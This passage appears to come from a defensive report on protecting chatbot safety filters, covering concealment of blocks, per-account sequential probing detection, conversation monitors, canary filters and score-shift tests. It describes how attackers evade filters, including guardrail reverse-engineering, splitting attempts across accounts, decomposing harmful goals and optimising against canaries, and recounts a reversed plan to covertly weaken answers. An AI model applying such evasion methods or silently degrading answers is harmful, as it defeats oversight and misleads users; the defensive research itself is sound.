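If a chatbot displays its answer as it writes it and stops halfway, the user can also see that an output filter acted and roughly which passage triggered it. The provider can hide this by holding back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, but every user would then wait longer for the first word.

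Other measures make it harder for attackers to practise on a substitute filter. McKenzie and colleagues advise against releasing the deployed filter or closely related ones, whether as downloadable models or through a moderation service. They also recommend training the filter on private data or building it from an unpublished pretrained model. Private data costs money to produce, though, and smaller developers who need a filter can't use an unpublished one, nor can outside researchers check it for faults.

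This kind of secrecy also weakens as attackers query the filter. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitated the filters on three commercial chatbots using only the chatbots' responses, matching more than 92% of the rules for under $85 in API fees. Matching a filter's rules doesn't by itself get an attacker past it, but at this price a provider shouldn't rely on secrecy for long.

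When filters differ, an attacker can also compare their responses to find which system will accept a particular request. Villa and colleagues sent 84 prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. DALL·E 2 alone rejected eight of them, and DALL·E 3 alone rejected 11. The researchers recommend putting the same filters on every model, including old ones.

That is compatible with the earlier evidence in favour of different kinds of filter. Filters in series should differ so that one catches what another misses. When filters run in parallel, each difference gives the attacker another chance, so they should be the same. Keeping them the same requires updating old products and, for probes, retraining on each model.

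### What honest users lose

Fable users benefit from the notices in the apps and the reason categories that Anthropic returns through the API. The filters also read files and search results, so without an explanation, a user who typed nothing suspicious may not know why a request was blocked. A professional who learns that a weaker model wrote an answer can check it more carefully. Users can also report mistaken blocks, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the filters. If users can't tell a filter's mistake from an ordinary refusal, the provider will get fewer useful reports and take longer to reduce false positives.

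The same notice confirms to an attacker that a filter acted. Anthropic's help page advises users to edit a blocked message and retry, which is also what an attacker would do. Naming the topic still reveals fairly little, because attackers already know what they asked about. The documented API response contains no score and doesn't show which stage of a cascade was decisive. For most products, it is sensible to tell users the topic and whether another model answered, but keep the score and the stage private.

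Publishing the general rules is also less risky than revealing how close a particular request came to passing. After bringing Fable 5 back in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity work that its filters should block, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's security), and the work they should allow, such as debugging and log analysis. A security professional can use the list to decide whether Fable is worth paying for. An attacker can learn from it what the filters should catch, but not which harmful requests they miss.

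Charging for blocked requests is an alternative to hiding information. If each blocked request cost, say, one cent, 500,000 of them would cost $5,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Charging also makes honest users pay for the filter's mistakes, so it makes sense that Anthropic charges only where false positives are rare.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic briefly went much further with requests for help in building frontier AI models. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks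 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers objected at once, including some who usually agree with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours, and flagged requests then visibly went to Opus 4.8 instead.

In the revised system card, Anthropic gives two reasons for restricting these requests. It worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, and it says that enforcing the rule through classifiers avoids helping those most willing to break its terms of service. Both reasons apply equally well to a visible block, so the card doesn't explain why Anthropic first hid the restriction.

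Anthropic explained the secrecy in a separate statement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

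This argument has some merit. If attackers can't tell when a filter has acted, they can't easily search for requests just outside its boundary, so the provider needs less of a safety margin. Goldman reports that Anthropic warned of more false positives when it made the safeguard visible. But by September, Anthropic counted frontier AI development among the categories with few false positives and charged for blocked requests in that category. Any increase in false positives from making the safeguard visible may therefore have been mostly temporary.

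Secretly weakening an answer is also much worse for honest users than sending a uniform refusal, because they may build on the poor answer when a refusal would have told them to go elsewhere. The weakening would have affected only 0.03% of traffic, but anyone doing AI research who got a disappointing answer would have had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

### What an attacker can still see

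Even when a refusal reveals very little, the attacker can still see whether an answer arrived and try to judge whether it helped. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the UK AISI work mentioned earlier, showed that an automated attack can succeed using only whether each query was answered. The answers may also be good, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that a well-resourced attacker could evade deployed filters and keep nearly all of the model's ability.

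How much an attacker can still learn depends on the task. Someone who asks for a working exploit can test it within minutes, while checking a dangerous laboratory procedure may take weeks of lab work. Concealment therefore protects better against misuse in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity, but honest scientists would have just as much trouble spotting a silently weakened answer.

Hiding details about why a request was blocked mainly forces the attacker to send more queries, which helps only if somebody notices the extra queries or they burden the attacker. It can also push attackers to practise on other systems. McKenzie and colleagues tested an attack prepared this way that needed only 40 queries to the target for each harmful request. They expected monitoring to be less likely to catch it than the version that learned from the target's refusals.

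## Detecting probing by a single account

An attacker's extra queries help the defender only if they are analyzed together. A filter that evaluates each request alone treats the five-hundredth attempt like the first. Stateful detection stores an account's earlier requests and looks for patterns across them, so it can find an attack in progress even when no single request stands out.

### Origins in image classifiers

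The idea comes from work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the picture slightly, checking the label and repeating. Chen, Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that this produces a long run of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely send.

Their detector stores each account's recent pictures. When a new one arrives, it finds the 50 most similar stored pictures and averages their distances from the new one:

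score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50

A score below a threshold counts as a detection. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a random stream of ordinary pictures. To compare pictures, they trained a small neural network to give similar codes to those that look alike to a person. Comparing raw pixels would have been easy to evade, since a slight rotation changes nearly all of them.

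Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off 288 detections and the other 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is as fast as the method allows, because it needs 50 earlier pictures to compare with. If the provider closes an account at each detection, even the attack with fewer detections needs 288 accounts to get one picture mislabelled. Chen and colleagues also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection.

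The method cannot detect an attack prepared on another model, and it is less effective once attackers know about it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adapted attacks did well against four such defences, including the original. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false positive rate.

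Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, used an account's history to catch people copying a model through its API. They measured how far each new query was from the closest earlier query given the same label. For ordinary customers these distances roughly follow a bell curve, while the artificial queries used for copying bunch up at a few values. Once an account had sent 100 queries, PRADA tested how well its distances fitted the curve. It caught some attacks on a digit classifier after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560. The researchers estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold would need at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA misses several other ways of copying a model.

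Juuti and colleagues also found an early case of an innocent user who looks like an attacker. A self-driving car repeatedly photographs the same road sign as it approaches, sending the classifier a series of very similar pictures. At the strictest threshold, which PRADA needed to catch one of the attacks, these pictures set off many false alarms.

### Signals in language-model traffic

Text is harder to compare than pictures because an attacker can reword a request completely. Ordinary users also send similar text far more often than similar pictures. A detector for a language model therefore has to compare meanings. It usually does this by turning each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of requests with similar meanings.

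| Signal | What to measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High flag rate | Share of the account's requests that a filter flags | Work on a sensitive subject |
| Near-identical requests | Similarity of each request to the account's earlier ones | Software filling in a template |
| Small edits after each block | Similarity of a flagged request to the next one | Rephrasing after a mistaken block |
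| One request on several models or in several languages | Matches across the logs of different routes | Automatic fallback, translation or a comparison of models |

To detect the same request sent in several languages, a defender needs an embedding model that places a sentence and its translation close together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) adds signals that develop more slowly within a session, such as drift in meaning and refusals that gradually soften.

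*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system can detect attacks from the similarity between requests alone. The system groups requests with similar embeddings. When a group has five requests, a language model reads a sample and decides whether they look like an attack. If they do, the system blocks every later request that joins the group. In tests with 35 harmful requests, this cut the success rate of UK AISI's automated attack from 77% to 0%, and that of another attack, in which an AI model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 80% to 9%.

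The share of ordinary requests blocked rose from 0.35% to 3.5%, though. The researchers also found that attackers can adapt to this kind of defence and then succeed nearly every time. Their system ignored accounts and grouped everybody's requests together, so one bad decision could block many users. If a provider kept a separate history for each account, a bad decision would affect only one customer.

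### A sequential test on flags

The flag rate is the easiest signal to analyse. Suppose filters flag 0.4% of an ordinary account's requests (p₀) and 50% of a prober's (p₁). The defender gives each account a running ratio that starts at 1 and changes with every request:

after a flag, multiply by p₁ / p₀ = 0.5 / 0.004 = 125

after a pass, multiply by (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) = 0.5 / 0.996 ≈ 0.502

The ratio measures how much better probing explains the account's record than ordinary use does. The defender raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For a one-in-a-million chance, the ratio has to reach a million. Each flag multiplies the ratio by 125, so three flags in a row are enough to raise it to nearly two million.

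For an ordinary account, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.004 × 125 + 0.996 × 0.502 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

So the ratio does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches a million is at most one in a million. This limit holds however long the account stays open, so the defender can check after every request without raising that chance. The rule is known as Ville's inequality, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor based on it.

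The time it takes to catch a prober depends on how much evidence each request adds on average. This is the relative entropy of the two flag rates, measured here in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

requests needed ≈ ln(1/α) / D

With these numbers D is about 2.07 nats, and ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, so the test needs about 7 requests. The exact average is closer to 8, since the last flag usually takes the ratio well past the threshold. A more careful prober is much harder to catch:

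| Share of prober's requests flagged | Evidence per request (nats) | Requests before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.07 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 60 |
| 2% | 0.016 | 850 |
| 0.5% | 0.00012 | 119,000 |

An automated attack that sends hundreds of thousands of queries from one account would set off the alarm even in the last row. A person who practises elsewhere and sends 50 careful requests probably wouldn't, even with a flag rate of 10%.

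### What the test assumes

The false-alarm limit depends on getting p₀ right. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that the limit can hold even when flags aren't independent. But the chance of a flag on an ordinary account's next request must never exceed p₀, whatever has happened on the account so far. Real users often break this condition, because someone whose question triggers the filter is likely to ask about the same subject again.

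The test also needs a reasonable guess at p₁. If the defender tunes it for a 50% flag rate and the prober's real rate is 2%, each request lowers the logarithm of the ratio by about 0.58 on average, so the account looks more innocent as probing continues. To avoid this, the defender can run the test for several flag rates at once and average the ratios. Averaging over the four rates in the table lowers the logarithm by at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, compared with using the best of the four alone. This adds less than one request to the detection time in the first row and about 85 in the third.

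Timing is another problem, since a prober may start with an old account. After 1,000 ordinary requests, the logarithm of the ratio in the first example has fallen to about −670. A prober who took over the account could then send more than 300 requests before the ratio even got back to 1. The usual remedy is a rule called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which never lets the score fall below zero:

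Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Here G is the account's score after each request and ℓ is the logarithm of that request's multiplier. The alarm goes off when G reaches 13.8. An old account can no longer use its past ordinary requests to offset later probing, but the guarantee is weaker. Each ordinary account now averages at least a million requests between false alarms, whereas before it had a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising one. Ten million accounts that each send 100 requests a month could therefore raise up to about 1,000 false alarms a month.

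### When every request looks harmless

CUSUM can also add up harmfulness scores within a conversation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited monitors of this kind. They ran 6,000 conversations with six open-weight models. In each conversation, an attacker spread a harmful goal over four turns, and 42.1% of these attacks succeeded.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
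| Jailbreak succeeded | 306 | 2,220 |
| No jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 |

The monitors caught 12.11% of the successful jailbreaks, and their reported false positive rate was 15.1%, so they were slightly less likely to raise an alarm when an attack worked than when it didn't.

The formula for the sequential test explains much of the low recall. A request for a polite payment reminder and a request for a list of a company's suppliers are both ordinary, even if the same person plans to send fake invoices. If an ordinary user and an attacker are equally likely to send each turn, its multiplier is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the score stays at zero however many turns the monitor adds up. The harmful purpose lies in the combination of requests, which the test misses because it scores each turn separately. Pratap and colleagues add that by the time enough of the plan was visible to raise the score,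 the jailbreak had already happened.

The audit is weaker evidence against monitors in general. The published monitor design it tested did not specify how to combine scores over time, so the auditors chose CUSUM. A running total also has little time to grow in four turns. A simple keyword scorer rated half the conversations and a language model rated the other half, and the pooled figures don't show whether one did better.

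The 15.1% figure does not show how often such a monitor would flag ordinary customers. The conversations without a jailbreak appear to be attacks that the models resisted, so many of the 523 "false" alarms may have correctly flagged users who were attempting an attack.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Monitors that judge a conversation as a whole have done much better. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on harmful tasks split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, with harmless tasks for comparison. One monitor reread the entire conversation after every message and judged the combined purpose of the requests. It caught about 95% of the harmful conversations with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

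Reading everything probably explains only part of the difference from the audit. A monitor that was given only the AI's latest message still caught 78%, so these attacks must have been easier to spot. A single AI model also wrote all the assistant's messages and simulated the assistant's tools, and the attackers did not try to evade the monitors.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether each monitor's first flag came between the AI's first harmful step and the completion of the task. For the monitor that caught 95%, it did so in only 17% of harmful conversations, and for the best of the others, in about half. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Several monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the AI had refused at the first harmful step. These faults are serious in a system that interrupts people's work, but they matter less to a defender looking for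 probers, because a refused attempt is still evidence about the account.

A 10% false positive rate is far too high for either purpose, however. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 1,000 flagged conversations would be an attack. The detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also had too many false positives. Adding the user's earlier messages cut its false positive rate from 51% to 22% and its miss rate from 6.3% to 4.2%, but no provider could act automatically on a detector that flags about a fifth of harmless conversations.

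Some newer monitors require more specific evidence before they raise an alarm. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines ten rules describing forbidden patterns within a turn or across neighbouring turns, such as a user setting a harmful goal and the model then giving real help with it. Every rule requires evidence from the model's reply, so a harmful request that the model refuses doesn't match any rule. This should reduce false alarms, but it makes the system less useful for detecting a prober who hasn't succeeded yet. Each alarm includes the turns that caused it, which should help a human reviewer.

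*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets the threshold to limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. The developer collects known attack conversations and chooses a threshold at which the monitor would have stopped enough of them in time. With 99 examples, the monitor has to stop 95 of them to guarantee that it stops 95% of new attacks. The guarantee assumes that new attacks come from the same mix as the examples, which stops being true when attackers study the defence. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

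### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers staged, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analyses 832 real accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru, Moix and Klein matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

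The riskiest accounts often used ordinary numbers and types of techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number explains about 7% of the variation in the score. The correlation for technical skill was only slightly higher, at 0.28, after the team excluded skill from the score. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. That group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack without a human directing each step.

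The content of people's requests was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic says it has expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the techniques associated with high scores.

A defender using a sequential test has reason not to rank accounts by their number of flags, because a beginner who asks clumsily for malware may set off far more flags than a professional. Guru and colleagues did not report flag counts, though, so their analysis doesn't show how well flags predict risk. It also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, and it has no comparison group of ordinary accounts. If quiet attackers are harder to catch, the sample probably understates how many there are.

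The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic thinks better detection may explain part of the increase. Either way, the mix of attackers changed within months, so a detector tuned on last year's bans may target the wrong people.

### Honest users who look like probers

Security researchers ask about attacks as part of their work. Suppose a filter flags 5% of one researcher's requests, and the provider runs a test tuned to catch probers who have 2% of their requests flagged. The researcher would trigger the test after about 210 requests, four times as fast as such a prober.

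In a large customer base, false alarms from such users would easily outnumber those that happen by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of ten million honest accounts belongs to such a researcher. The one-in-a-million limit allows at most about ten false alarms from the ordinary accounts, while nearly all of the 10,000 researchers would eventually set off an alarm. Making α smaller hardly helps, because even at one in a billion, the researcher would set off an alarm after only about 320 requests.

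A better remedy is to compare researchers with other researchers. If the provider verifies their work and sets p₀ at 5% for them, a prober with a 50% flag rate still sets off the alarm after about 17 requests. A prober with a 2% flag rate would go undetected, so a verified account becomes more valuable to steal. Anthropic already sends some of this work through its Cyber Verification Program, but Guru and colleagues do not say whether verified accounts have different alarm thresholds.

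Evaluators are harder to accommodate because they really are probing. An academic who measures a filter's miss rate may send thousands of harmful requests, reword the blocked ones and repeat the set on five models in two languages, which would produce every signal in the table above. Nothing in the requests reliably distinguishes this work from an attack, so the provider has to know about it beforehand. Registering with the provider is easy for a testing firm under contract, but less attractive to an independent researcher who wants to publish criticism of the company.

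People who rephrase after a mistaken block are probably the largest group. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.4% of a user's questions, and each rewording has a 50% chance of being flagged again. If the user rewords a flagged question twice, about one question in 1,000 leads to three flags in a row, enough for an alarm in the first example. If flags were independent, the rate would be about one in 16 million.

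Counting a run of similar flagged requests as a single flag would protect honest users who retry a question, but it would also hide a prober who edits the same prompt 300 times. The provider could instead ignore the first few retries of each question. Most honest users will have given up or got an answer by then, and the provider would discard little of the evidence against an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts.

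The way a user edits requests may also help reveal probing. An honest user is likely to explain the purpose of the question or ask for something narrower. A prober tends to keep the harmful request and change the wording around it. After a success, the prober may reuse that wording with a different harmful request. A language model could look for these differences in only the few accounts that reach the alarm threshold, which would limit the extra computation. None of these studies measured how well this works on real customers, and a patient attacker could imitate an honest user's edits or divide the attempts among several accounts.

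## Comparing filters with one another to detect targeted evasion

An attacker who splits attempts among several accounts, or practises on another system first, may leave no suspicious history on any one account. The finished prompt can still reveal the attack, because the attacker shaped it to get past one particular filter and a different filter may well flag it. When the main filter passes a request that a second filter flags, the disagreement is some evidence that somebody tailored the request to the main filter.

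A provider can use a second filter, called a canary filter, for this comparison. It works best if it only writes to a log. If it blocked requests, attackers could learn from the blocks and tailor their prompts to both filters. Because they never see the log, they can't learn from it or copy the canary by studying a chatbot's responses, which is how Yao and colleagues copied deployed filters. But attackers keep getting answers until somebody reacts to the log, so a silent canary is more useful against projects that need many harmful answers than against those that need one or two.

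### Turning disagreements into an alarm

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) recommends that the provider choose a canary that attackers haven't optimised against, measure how often it disagrees with the main filter on ordinary traffic, set a threshold for an acceptable false positive rate, and raise an alert only when disagreement stays high.

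Disagreement can mean two things here. One rule measures the distance between the two scores:

disagreement = |canary score − main filter's score|

The other rule counts only requests that the main filter scores below 0.5 and the canary scores at 0.5 or above, so it counts a request with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, which hardly differ. The distance rule ignores such requests, but it counts requests that the main filter scores much higher than the canary does, most of which the main filter blocks anyway.

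Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, and its main filter and canary ordinarily disagree on 0.5% of them, or 5,000. An attacker then gets about 530 tailored requests past the main filter, and the canary flags 400 of them. These extra disagreements can be hard to notice because real traffic changes with the news, school terms and product launches. If the daily total of disagreements drifts by 10% from one day to the next, it moves by 500 without any attacker, which is enough to hide the extra 400. They would be obvious if ordinary disagreements were independent, because the daily total would then have a standard deviation of only about 70.

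The same 400 disagreements stand out clearly in a single account where the provider expected 2. If disagreements are independent, an account that averages 2 a day would reach 12 by chance on only about one day in 700,000. The sequential test described earlier also works here if it counts disagreements instead of flags. Leong didn't test counts per account, so the case for using them rests on the arithmetic. Counting per account also fails if the attacker spreads the 400 disagreements over 200 accounts, which adds only 2 to each.

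### Why filters disagree without an attacker

Filters often disagree because they follow different rules. Fasching and Lelkes's *Model-Dependent Moderation* compared seven systems for detecting hate speech and found that the verdict depended largely on which system was used. One test sentence used a slur to say that all members of a group are great people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful whatever the context, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the positive sentiment. A provider that paired one system of each kind would log a disagreement whenever someone wrote such a sentence. Training or prompting the canary on the main filter's rules should remove many of these disagreements.

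Some filters also flag far too many harmless items. Hu's *Safety-Flag* tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated filters on the same items, and one model flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* tested five production filters on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two collections that test for excessive refusal. At their default settings, the filters rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt brought false positives down to between 11% and 23%, but detection of real jailbreaks fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Recalibrating a poor canary can therefore leave it detecting few jailbreaks.

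The ordinary rate of disagreement also depends on the subject. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) had three AI models judge 200 items in each of several scenarios and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Average kappa was 0.84 in one scenario, 0.72 in another and 0.44 in a third.

A single company-wide baseline for how often filters disagree is risky because the rate can change with the mix of requests. Suppose two filters disagree on 0.2% of coding requests and 2% of medical ones, and traffic is 90% coding and 10% medical. The overall disagreement rate is 0.38%. If the medical share rises to 15%, the overall rate rises to 0.47%, an increase of nearly a quarter, even though the rate within each subject is the same. A provider can avoid this problem by keeping a separate baseline for each subject.

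Product changes can also shift the baseline rate of disagreement between filters. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless Wikipedia articles to queries, as a search feature might, and found that the articles pushed filters towards a verdict of "safe". If a new search feature affects the main filter and the canary differently, disagreements will jump on the day it launches.

### How well canaries caught tailored inputs

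Leong's main filter was a small text classifier, DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters. An automated search tried to add a short string of text to each of 100 harmful prompts so that the filter would score it as safe. After the attack, 49 prompts scored below 0.5 (two of them had started there). Leong then scored those 49 with other filters:

| Canary | Evading inputs flagged | Clean or harmless inputs flagged |
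|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 of 49 (75.5%) | About 5%, by design |
| Text-Moderation | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | About 5%, by design |
| Both of these | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 5% to 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41 of 49 (83.7%) | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | 0.6% |

The first three rows use the distance rule, with a threshold that 5% of clean inputs exceed. The last two use the other rule and general-purpose models that Leong prompted to rate safety, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Adding ShieldGemma as a third canary to the first two caught nothing more, and each extra canary adds false alarms.

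A control experiment shows that the tailored text affected Llama Guard more than random gibberish did. When Leong added random text of the same length to the same prompts, disagreement crossed the threshold in only 6 of 49 cases (12.2%). Tailored text produced clearly more disagreement than random text only in pairs that included the attacked filter, not in pairs of the other three. A provider with several filters could use this pattern to work out which one an attacker is targeting.

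Even with a good canary, one disagreement can't justify automatic action, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were a tailored attack that had got past the main filter, only around 1% of GPT-4o mini's disagreements with that filter would be attacks. At Leong's prices, running GPT-4o mini on a million requests would cost about $33, compared with $300 for GPT-5.1, so a defender could afford to collect evidence on every account and wait for it to build up.

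The sample has only 49 inputs, so the true rate for Llama Guard could plausibly lie anywhere from 62% to 85%. Every attack also targeted the same small classifier. Language matters too, since GPT-4o mini caught only 63% of the evading prompts in Spanish. The kind of attack may matter most. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, at least one of two attack methods got past the strongest safeguard in 64 attempts, but both succeeded in only three of them. A canary's detection rate on one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on another.

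Leong also tried an attacker that reworded the prompts, using the filter's scores as feedback. It got only 1 of 30 prompts past DeBERTa. GPT-4o mini gave that prompt the highest possible harm score, but one case is far too little evidence that canaries work against skilful rewording, which is closer to what most human attackers do.

Reasoning models write hidden working before they answer, and this counts towards the limit on output length. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no safety score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, they scored almost all of them and correctly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Software that reads an empty reply as "safe" would disable this canary without anyone noticing. Providers should count missing scores separately, particularly because o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 2.5 times as many tokens for the attack prompts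 as for simple harmless ones.

### Does the canary need a different architecture?

Leong's results don't support choosing a canary built as differently as possible from the main filter, even though similar models tend to share jailbreaks. The largest average gap between scores, 0.90, came from DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which have the same architecture and size and were fine-tuned on the same public dataset. Whether two filters belonged to the same family explained only 1.1% of the variation in their disagreement (p = 0.070).

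These results don't rule out that a different architecture helps, and a larger study might find that it does. Leong compared only four models, and the six possible pairs reuse the same models and prompts, so they are not six independent tests.

A plausible explanation is that the automated search exploits accidental features of the exact filter it attacks, many of which even a closely related filter lacks. This would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that the best attack often changed between models trained separately on the same data. Yang's earlier result showed that a judge and a pattern filter cover each other's gaps better than two judges do, but it concerned mistakes that no attacker had provoked. A provider might reasonably use different kinds of filter to block content and still use a close relative of the main filter as a canary.

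### Attackers who know about the canary

Leong tested a stronger attacker, who had the weights of both filters and tried to lower both scores at once. On 11 of 20 prompts, both scores ended below 0.5, so neither filter would have flagged the request. Some of those prompts had already scored below 0.5 before the attack. Of the 13 prompts in the full set that both filters had initially scored as harmful, the attacker succeeded on 6.

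The two filters were the same model saved at two points in its training, which probably made them easier to fool at the same time. But Leong points out a flaw in the search method, so a better attacker might have succeeded more often. The experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do against filters from different families.

Another attacker tried to lower the main filter's score while keeping it close to the canary's. If the canary's score stays fixed, this attack stops making progress when

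canary score − main filter's score = 1 / (2λ)

where λ is the weight that the attacker puts on keeping the scores close. With λ = 2 the gap is 0.25. If the canary's score is 1, the main filter's score gets stuck near 0.75 and the filter still blocks the request. This attack failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of filters, and in nine of those the score did stop near 0.75. It failed on only 3 of 10 with another pair. The formula isn't a guarantee, since the attacker chooses λ and can use another method altogether. It does describe a real trade-off for this kind of attacker, because a smaller λ allows a lower score on the main filter but leaves a larger gap for the provider to notice.

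Attackers who can't see the canary have to hope that a prompt tailored to the main filter will also get past the canary. It did in 2 of the 28 cases in which the canary had first scored the prompt as harmful. This low rate is the best argument for keeping the canary private and not letting its verdicts affect what users see.

### Requests on which both filters agree

A canary adds nothing when both filters reach the same verdict. In a separate trial, Leong tested 50 harmful prompts with GPT-4o mini as the main filter and GPT-4.1 as the canary, and only one prompt caused an alarm. The models' average scores were 0.81 and 0.78, so both generally recognised the prompts as harmful, and the main filter would have blocked most of them anyway. The low detection rate matters only if somebody uses the canary to count attacks, including failed ones.

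Comparing two filters doesn't reveal a harmful request that both score as safe. Both can miss a request because its topic is new to them or because each part is harmless by itself. For new topics, a provider can look for unfamiliar conversations instead of disagreement between filters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system built around a filter that the security company Sangfor runs in production. The system measures how far each conversation lies from the ten most similar ones in the filter's training data, and keeps those whose distance is above the 99th percentile for further checking. The threshold changes after each retraining, so a topic no longer counts as new once the filter has learned it. Even familiar traffic would produce about 10,000 conversations per million to check.

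Cascades create another gap, because the second stage can't act as a canary for requests that the first stage clears. The provider could run the second stage on a random sample of those requests. If it catches 75% of tailored requests and the provider samples 1%, an attacker who gets 100 requests past the first stage has a 53% chance of causing at least one disagreement. With a 10% sample, that attacker would cause seven or eight disagreements on average, compared with 0.05 for an honest account of the same size. The provider could also sample more heavily from accounts with recent flags, because a prober's first success usually comes after a run of failures. This analysis is an inference from how cascades work, and Leong's experiments did not include a cascade.

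### Detecting a change in the scores

A provider can also compare today's requests as a group with an earlier group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this with the main filter's scores. For every possible score x, it takes the share of recent requests that score x or less and the share of reference requests that do, then finds the largest difference:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of reference requests score 0.1 or less but only 80% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.15. The provider raises an alarm when D exceeds a level that ordinary traffic rarely reaches.

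Leong ran this test on 800 artificial streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as reworded harmful prompts or real jailbreaks. The runs covered four filters and used recent groups of 100 or 200 requests. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream set off no alarm. With groups of 100, the average delay was 39.7 requests. All 800 changed streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of early or false alarms, not missed changes.

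The number of requests needed to detect an attack depended on both the filter and how the attacker changed the requests. On average, DeBERTa's monitor detected rewording after 28 requests and tailored suffixes after about 37, while ShieldGemma's monitor needed 86 requests for rewording and 28 for suffixes. Each filter therefore needs its own monitor settings.

The change was much easier to detect in these streams than it would be in real traffic, because every request after the 500th was of the new kind. When Leong simulated a partial change, KS reached an 80% detection rate only when about 20% of requests were different. The attacker in the earlier example accounts for 0.05% of the day's requests. CUSUM, the running total used earlier for single accounts, detected a change that affected just 4% of requests, but only after about 930 requests.

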